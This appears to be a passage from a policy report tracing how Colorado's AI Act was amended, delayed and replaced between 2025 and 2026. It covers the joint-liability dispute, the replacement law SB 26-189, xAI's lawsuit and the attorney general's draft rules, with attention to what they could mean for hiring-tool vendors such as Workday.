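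Industry was divided. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association all testified for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). The bankers objected that the bill's exemption for anti-fraud systems did not cover consequential decisions, and that banks might have to notify a customer each time they blocked a suspicious card payment. TechNet wanted narrower appeals, clearer definitions and more than seven days to cure violations, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025).

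Labor and consumer groups had little reason to rescue the bill. Forseth, whose AFL-CIO was neutral, said industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and still could not agree among itself. That figure seems too high. Of industry's five December proposals, the bill fully adopted one, ending self-reporting, and partly adopted another, narrowing the definitions. It limited appeals but did not turn them into complaints to the attorney general, tightened the rules on cures, and let the attorney general demand records without first showing reasonable cause. But it also abolished the duty of care, which was not among the five proposals.

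The lobbying disclosures in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) list the health insurer Cigna as the bill's only registered supporter. The Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association opposed the bill, Salesforce, Google and Amazon sought amendments, and Consumer Reports and BSA were monitoring it. Workday has no entry, did not testify, and is not known to have made any public statement on the bill. It had no entry in 2024 either, so its absence is only weak evidence that it was inactive. These records don't show whether Workday preferred the Act, the amendments or a longer delay.

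Rodriguez said neither side was happy with his bill, and the committee killed it at his request by 5 votes to 2. Polis appeared surprised. Later that day, Polis joined Weiser, Denver's mayor, US Senator Michael Bennet and two members of Congress in asking legislators to delay the Act until January 2027. Their request left the disputed terms for later negotiation.

On the evening of May 6, House Democrats tried to attach that delay to SB 25-322, a bill about the attorney general's handling of consumer protection claims. The bill needed preliminary approval by midnight to leave time for final votes on the session's last day. Representative William Lindstedt proposed the amendment, according to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025). He argued that legislators needed time to get the rules right and that people could otherwise lose their jobs.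 IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in the bill in the hours before the debate.

Titone would accept only the April 14 date that Rodriguez had offered, and the House rejected her amendment to adopt it. She argued that companies had already had plenty of time and would use any more to seek the law's repeal. House leaders limited debate to an hour, and the bill passed on a voice vote after 11:30 p.m. With one procedural step left, Majority Leader Monica Duran tried to block further amendments but lost the vote, 30 to 34. Titone then talked through a series of amendments until 11:59, killing the bill and the delay it contained, according to Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025).

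The session ended the next day with the Act and its start date unchanged. Rodriguez said he would resume talks with the parties in the coming weeks, according to the Kiowa County Press.

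## The August 2025 special session, the delay and the law that replaced the Act

Governor Polis called legislators back to Denver on August 21, 2025, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap that a new federal tax law had opened. He also put the AI Act on the agenda, and his order cited "widespread agreement that changes need to be made" to lower its costs for government and business, according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session*. The regular session would not begin until January, only weeks before the Act was due to take effect on February 1. Rodriguez, who controlled the Senate calendar, thought the subject too "messy" for a short session and suspected that opponents wanted "to kill my policy".

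Legislators introduced four competing bills. The table draws on Simon's comparison in *Colorado's AI Act*, on Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025) and on the Colorado General Assembly's *HB25B 1009* (2025).

| Bill | What it would have done at first | Main backers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB25B-004 | Replace the Act with disclosure duties and shared liability | Rodriguez, Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon; unions and consumer groups | Became a delay to June 30, 2026 |
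| HB25B-1008 | Rely on existing civil rights and consumer protection law, mostly from 2027 | Moderate Democrats and some Republicans; Ibotta and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition | Sponsors cut it to a delay until October 2026 and held it in reserve |
| SB25B-008 | Repeal the Act and substitute anti-discrimination language that applied to any technology | Republicans | Did not become law |
| HB25B-1009 | Limit the Act to employment and public safety, exempt smaller businesses, and start in August 2027 | Republicans | A committee killed it, 8 to 4 |

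HB25B-1009 would have exempted lenders, landlords and insurers from the Act but kept hiring tools under it. The bill was attractive to much of the industry, but it might have done little for Workday beyond delaying the law and exempting the company's smallest customers. There is no evidence of which bill Workday preferred.

### A transparency bill that became a delay

Rodriguez called his bill the "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act". It would have ended employers' impact assessments and developers' duty of reasonable care, as Fisher Phillips noted, but it would probably have covered more tools than the 2024 Act. The committee version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* covered tools whose output was "a contributing factor" in a decision, and it expressly included any score or ranking that a human reviewer considered. Workday's "controlling factor" test would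 have exempted most of these tools.

Employers would have had to tell applicants in advance which tool they would use, at what stage of hiring, and who made it. Within 30 days of using it, they would have had to send each person a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the result. In the earlier example, the employer would have had to send a list to all 500 applicants, including the 50 it interviewed. The vendor would have had to analyze how its tool might violate discrimination or consumer protection law and give that analysis to its customers.

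A Senate committee passed the bill 4 to 3 on August 21, but it then stalled for three days. On Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez added a delay from February to May 2026. He also had the Appropriations Committee's membership changed to get the bill through, a highly unusual step in the middle of a session, according to KUNC's *Democrats are finalizing deal on tweaks* (2025). The committee approved the bill 4 to 3. Senator Judy Amabile, the only Democrat to vote no, worried that haste would have unintended consequences.

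That night, Democratic leaders told colleagues they had the framework of a deal with unions, consumer advocates, schools and part of the tech industry. Simon reports that Rodriguez had given up the list of 20 characteristics. Representatives of the largest tech companies complained that negotiators had excluded them.

The deal collapsed on Monday morning. Rodriguez then replaced his entire rewrite with an amendment that changed "February 1, 2026" to "June 30, 2026" throughout the Act, which gave companies about two months more than he had offered on Sunday. Titone took her name off the bill, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road", according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). The Senate passed the delay that day, the House passed it on August 26, and Polis signed it on August 28, as Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025)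 records.

### The dispute over joint liability

The negotiators disagreed mainly about who should pay when an AI tool led to discrimination. SB25B-004 would have made developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable" for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the tool facilitated. An injured person could then have collected the whole loss from either company, whatever its share of the fault. Colorado law normally limits each defendant's liability to its own share, and the bill would have expressly overridden that limit.

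In a hypothetical case, a court finds that a hiring tool discriminated against an applicant, costing her $100,000, and assigns 70 percent of the fault to the employer and 30 percent to the vendor.

If each company pays only its own share, the employer owes $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. If the employer is bankrupt, the applicant may get only the vendor's $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $100,000 from the vendor. The vendor could then try to recover $70,000 from the employer, but would probably get little of it. The rule protects the applicant by making the vendor bear the risk that its customer cannot pay.

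An employer could also have had to cover an insolvent vendor's $30,000. But a large vendor has many customers and could have been sued along with any of them. In ten such cases, each with a bankrupt employer, the vendor would have owed $1 million instead of $300,000.

The committee version gave developers a defense, or "safe harbor", if a customer had misused the tool. The developer had to prove that the misuse caused the violation and that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. It also had to show either that it did not intend the misuse and could not reasonably have foreseen it, or that it had specifically forbidden the misuse in its disclosures. A vendor that told employers never to reject people on a score alone, and wrote this into its contracts, could probably have used the defense if an employer did so anyway. The defense would not have helped if the employer had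 followed the instructions and the tool had still discriminated.

Rodriguez removed the safe harbors during debate on the Senate floor, according to Simon. A vendor could then have owed the whole $100,000 even if the customer had ignored the vendor's instructions. The vendor could still have required customers by contract to reimburse it, but that promise would be worth little if the customer went bankrupt. Simon writes that the industry considered this exposure unacceptable and that Rodriguez tried too late to withdraw the liability provision.

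The removal of the safe harbors is a plausible reason for the deal's sudden collapse, although KUNC attributed the collapse to the liability dispute in general and did not mention them. The largest companies were already unhappy on Sunday night, so restoring the safe harbors might not have won them over. Even with the defense in place, they would have been jointly liable for discrimination by tools that customers used as intended.

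Route Fifty's *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected* (2025) reported Titone's argument that developers "have the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does". There is a good practical case for this, since a vendor can test a tool and correct it for every customer, while an employer with 400 staff may not be able to inspect it at all. Rodriguez said that businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had come together, but that "big tech" did not like the liability.

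In their public statements, business groups mostly talked about needing more time. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce thanked Rodriguez for not "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process". Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association said the delay would allow work on "practical solutions". Neither explained in these statements what was wrong with joint liability. The obvious objection is that a vendor does not choose whom its customers hire and cannot supervise how they use its scores.

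Workday makes a similar argument in *Mobley*, but is not known to have made it in this debate. The plaintiffs there have to persuade the court that Workday acted as its customers' agent. SB25B-004 might have removed that requirement for people suing under Colorado law. But the bill also said it provided no basis for a private right to sue, and courts would have had to decide how to reconcile the two provisions.

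### The lobbyists and Workday

More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill in Colorado's 100-member legislature, according to an Axios analysis of state records that Simon quotes. Amazon, major health care companies and TechNet each hired several lobbyists.

*The big winner of the special session* (Bzdek, 2025) wrongly attributes all 150 to the tech industry. The lobbying disclosures in FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) show that the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado registered in support of the bill. They also show that a lobbying firm for Amazon registered as "monitoring" it, so a client's official position may reveal little about how hard it was lobbying.

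It is unclear whether Workday was among the more than 100 clients, because press accounts of the count name only a few and Workday is not one of them. Workday has made no known public statement on the joint liability provision, the failed deal or the delay. Its clear interest in the liability provision is not evidence that the company lobbied against it.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Simon thought the industry had failed, since the Act's duties were intact and its sponsors had already been willing to accept a delay. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) warned that companies now had another legislative session in which to weaken the law or get it repealed. Oduro's warning proved more accurate. Legislators replaced the Act less than two months before the new deadline, although Simon had predicted that wholesale changes so close to it would be practically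 impossible.

### The 2026 proposal and xAI's lawsuit

On March 17, 2026, a work group backed by Polis proposed replacing most of the Act with notice and disclosure rules. The proposal dropped risk programs, impact assessments, annual reviews and reports of discrimination, according to Law and the Workplace (2026), a law blog. It also moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The law that passed followed the proposal closely.

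Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the Act in April (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The US Justice Department joined the challenge, which led to a halt in enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government, a central claim was that the Act violated AI developers' free speech rights by making them build pro-diversity preferences into their systems. The new law drops the Act's exemption for using AI to increase diversity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said in May that there was "really nothing to litigate now", though Mills still described the case as continuing in October.

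The lawsuit weakened the Act's supporters in the final negotiations. If they had blocked a new law, the Act would have taken effect on June 30 with its enforcement in doubt.

Rodriguez sponsored the replacement, SB 26-189. He told a Senate committee on May 5 that the Act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" tech companies were spending, called the new bill "not as comprehensive" and said "I am not happy with that", Westword reported. In a public statement, he called the same bill an "appropriate balance". The legislature passed it one day before the session ended, and Polis signed it on May 14.

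### What SB 26-189 changed

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology", which includes many ordinary computer programs as well as AI, if it "materially influences" a consequential decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a tool's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The table compares this with the Act and the committee version of SB25B-004.

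| | Colorado AI Act | SB25B-004 rewrite | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the output must matter | Capable of altering the outcome | A contributing factor | More than trivial, and affects the outcome |
| Liability between vendor and customer | No special rule | Joint and several, with a misuse defense | By share of fault |
| Impact assessment | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Human review after a rejection | Where technically feasible | Not required | Where commercially reasonable |

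If the employer in the earlier example interviews only the tool's top 50 applicants, the new law should cover the tool. If recruiters instead read all 500 applications and give the score little weight, the employer could argue that the score was trivial or changed nothing for most applicants. The Act would have covered the tool in both cases.

The law also excludes tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review. Cody Barela, a Denver lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that some makers of hiring tools might avoid some obligations by saying their products only help to organize information. Workday's usual statement that a human makes the final decision would probably not be enough to qualify for this exclusion.

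Industry got most of the liability terms it had wanted in August. A developer or deployer is responsible for unlawful discrimination only to the extent of its own fault, according to Argento, Gordon and Wang (2026), in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*. In the $100,000 example, the vendor would owe $30,000 even if the employer were bankrupt, unless existing law made the two jointly liable. A vendor is not liable if a customer uses the tool in a way the vendor did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or agree to.

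But the law also generally voids contract terms that shift a company's own liability for discrimination to the other party. The vendor could not make the employer reimburse its $30,000 unless the employer had used the tool in an unintended way and the vendor had met its documentation duties. Vendors with enough bargaining power to insist on such terms generally lost that protection.

The new law no longer requires employers to run risk programs, write impact assessments, review their tools annually or report discrimination to the attorney general. It also removes the duty of reasonable care (Davis Polk, 2026). Impact assessments were a central part of the approach Workday had promoted, and the company had defended them in 2024 as a "tried and tested tool".

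Employers must still give notice before using a covered tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, they must explain the tool's role and how to ask for more information, including the name of its developer. Rejected applicants can correct wrong data and request human review. The law has no exemption for small employers. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and must first give companies 60 days to correct any fixable violation.

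The right to human review may prove weak. Argento and colleagues suggest that an employer could call review commercially unreasonable if it made the tool too expensive to be worth using. In the earlier example, the employer might use that argument to deny review to all 450 rejected applicants. The argument would be strongest for employers with the most applicants.

### The attorney general's draft rules

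The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules before January 1, 2027. His office published a draft on August 11, 2026 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office issued a revised draft on October 6. No final version is known to have appeared by early December.

The October draft would presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), who describes the provision in comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, says a company could rebut the presumption by showing that:

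- it had consistently applied a hard cut-off;
- the reviewer had independently examined substantial information;
- other evidence from the time showed that the tool had not materially influenced the decision.

The draft would create a presumption that an applicant's low score mattered if a recruiter saw it and rejected her. The employer might rebut this with notes showing that the recruiter read her whole application and found that she lacked a required qualification. The presumption would not apply if the recruiter interviewed her despite the score. Critics of Workday's model bill had complained that employers could simply claim that a human had made the decision, and the draft would require employers to support that claim with evidence.

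Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree independently, and the draft would treat this as a sign of influence. This is a fair criticism of the presumption as a measure of influence. But usually only the employer has records of how its recruiters decided, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for them.

The draft would also let people obtain the final score or rank a covered tool gave them, but it would not let them have it corrected. This could matter more to Workday than the presumption. An applicant rejected by a Workday customer might learn for the first time how the software had rated her, if the customer had used it in a way the law covers. Crenshaw wants companies to disclose only the types of data behind a score, arguing that the scores could reveal how a proprietary model works.

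At the October hearing, business groups asked for more time to comply, Law360 reported. The attorney general's office had said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw noted that this promise was not binding. The privacy group EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would still let companies that use these tools avoid responsibility for harm.

Workday is not known to have commented publicly on the work group's proposal, xAI's lawsuit, SB 26-189 or the draft rules. Bloomberg Government's account of the pressure for a narrower law names the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Amazon and OpenAI, but does not name Workday.
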